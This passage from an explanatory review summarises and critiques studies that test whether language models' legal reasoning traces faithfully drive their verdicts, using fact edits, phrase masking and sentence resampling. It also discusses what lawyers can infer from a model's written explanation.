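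With 500 cases, the margin of error is three to four points, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Even the best version failed in about 85 cases, meaning that none of its outputs shifted in the right direction when a decisive fact changed.

The order of reasoning in the larger model's explanations strongly affected how the final model responded to changes in the facts. The larger model was given the real judgment in each case, and in early experiments it tended to start from the outcome and justify it backwards, so Kang and colleagues instructed it to reason forwards from the facts. When they repeated the whole training process with answer-first explanations, the final model passed only 60% of the fact edits, compared with 83% with forward reasoning. Its score for predicting sentences fell much less, from 0.551 to 0.522. Two models can therefore predict outcomes about equally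 well and still differ a lot in how they respond to the facts.

The 83% is probably an overestimate. Only one of the three outputs had to change, and the definition sets no minimum size for the change. A model could pass by raising a sentence from 10 to 11 months when the new injury called for at least three years. An unstable model would also sometimes move its sentence in the right direction by chance, and Kang and colleagues don't report how often the outputs changed after edits to irrelevant facts.

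They conclude that the written reasoning drives the prediction, but they didn't test that. They edited the case description, and a model can read the new fact there and change its predicted sentence without relying on its own written steps.

One of their printed examples also shows why a lawyer still has to read the reasoning. A man pushes his neighbour in a dispute over drainage pipes and breaks the neighbour's leg. The trace identifies the right article and charge, then reduces the sentence to 10 months on the ground that the man surrendered voluntarily, but the printed facts include no surrender. Someone grading each step against those facts would label this one erroneous. A test that edits the facts could easily miss the error because there is no surrender in them to edit.

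### Masking phrases in a case description

In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose ten phrases from each case description and hid them in every possible combination, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions. For each version, they scored how strongly the model favoured a particular judgment, such as "assault".

They then broke the scores down into the effects of single phrases and groups of phrases. An AND effect appears only when every phrase in a group is visible. Leaving aside the other effects, the AND effect of two phrases is:

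- effect = score with both − score with only the first − score with only the second + score with neither

If these scores were 2.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the effect would be 0.4, which is how much the two phrases together add beyond the sum of their separate effects. An OR effect appears when at least one phrase in the group is visible.

Sixteen legal experts and volunteers labelled each phrase relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, causing a slight injury. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. For a judgment about Andy, "bit" is relevant and "morning" is irrelevant. "With a shovel" and "death" are forbidden because they describe what Bob did.

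An AND effect counts as reliable if the group contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. An OR effect counts as reliable in proportion to the share of relevant phrases in its group. The overall measure is:

- reliable share = total size of the reliable effects ÷ total size of all the main effects

The sizes don't show whether an effect raises or lowers the score. For Andy's case, the reliable share was 41.5% for SaulLM-7B, a model trained on English-language legal texts, and 44.5% for BAI-Law-13B, a Chinese legal model, though both models gave a correct judgment. Chen and colleagues tested four models, two of them general-purpose, on 100 cases from each of five data sets. They report that over half of the effects were unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the judgment.

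This doesn't mean that more than half of each verdict depends on the wrong facts, because the effects of different phrases can cancel out. For SaulLM-7B, three forbidden phrases had individual effects of −1.04 ("death"), +0.93 ("with a shovel") and +0.19 ("injuring"). Their sizes add up to 2.16 in the unreliable total, but their combined effect on the score is only +0.08. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and data set, cancellation removed more than 60% of the total.

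A high reliable share does not rule out a serious fault either. In another case, two men with a knife rob Andy on his way home. SaulLM-7B gave the judgment "robbery" when Andy was described as a judge, but "not mentioned" when he was described as a volunteer, although the victim's job has no bearing on whether this was a robbery. The reliable share was over 80% in both versions.

Chen and colleagues also found that single phrases and small groups of phrases had most of the influence, and they think this challenges the idea that models can follow long chains of reasoning. However, the scores measure how readily a model gives the judgment directly from the case description. A model that first wrote a trace might combine the facts differently.

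### Sentences that change a verdict of guilty or innocent

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz tested individual sentences in legal reasoning traces, which the larger legal studies do not do. Their work was an informal, exploratory five-day student project, which they describe on the forum LessWrong.

Researchers had models decide between "guilty" and "innocent" in 92 invented criminal cases. In 18 of the cases, each verdict came up in at least three of ten sampled traces. For these, a 70-billion-parameter model rewrote one sentence of a trace at a time and continued from there, as in *Thought Anchors*. The influential sentences were mostly ones that recalled facts, whereas in mathematics, sentences that set a plan or reconsidered a step had mattered most.

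That fits the work of a judge, who often has to weigh many facts instead of planning a calculation. It may also reflect how common such sentences are, since recalled facts made up much of both models' traces in the experiment. The choice of cases also matters, because a sentence is more likely to change a verdict that was already close to 50/50.

In a separate test on an 8-billion-parameter model, JeaniceK and colleagues made the model give a verdict after each sentence it wrote. One defendant, Brooks, has 47 grams of cocaine, and the law presumes intent to sell above 28 grams. The model leaned sharply towards "guilty" after a sentence about the quantity and the drug paraphernalia. It returned to neutral after the next sentence, which gave Brooks's explanation that he uses the scales for his diet and the bags for food. In some traces, the model changed sides near the end. At least in these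 cases, the verdict seems to have been undecided while the model was writing.

They also noticed little overlap between the sentences that different tests identified as important. They judged this by eye and used different models for different tests, so differences between the tests may not explain the mismatch.

### What a lawyer can infer from a good explanation

A lawyer can use the argument in a model's explanation if a grader finds that every step is true, relevant and properly inferred, and that nothing important is missing. The argument's soundness doesn't depend on how the model produced it. But the lawyer can't infer from the grade that the model would have reached a different verdict under a different law, or that it will treat the next case the same way. This limit matters most when an organisation uses a model for many decisions and keeps the explanations as a record of the reasons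 for them.

To support that use, someone would have to test the model on sets of cases like the five versions of Dan's and measure how often the verdict changes when it should and how often it changes when it shouldn't. On ContractNLI, these two rates differed by 39 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The test should also check that each verdict is right, since a verdict can change from one wrong answer to another. A few hundred cases would be much better than 30. With 400, the margin of error for each rate is at most about five points.

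The invented rule in Dan's case would be especially useful because it changes only the law. Replacing Article 8 with Article 3 also changes the question, so an unchanged verdict is hard to interpret. If the model receives the text of a new rule with the same question and facts, and its verdict changes as the rule requires, the rule is much more likely to be the reason.

A model could pass all of these tests and still make little use of its written reasoning. To check that, a researcher could give the model the edited case with its trace from the original case, and see whether the verdict follows the edited case or the trace. The researcher would also have to test the same model the lawyer uses. None of these four studies reports changing the law, the facts or the trace for a model with more than 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger commercial models.
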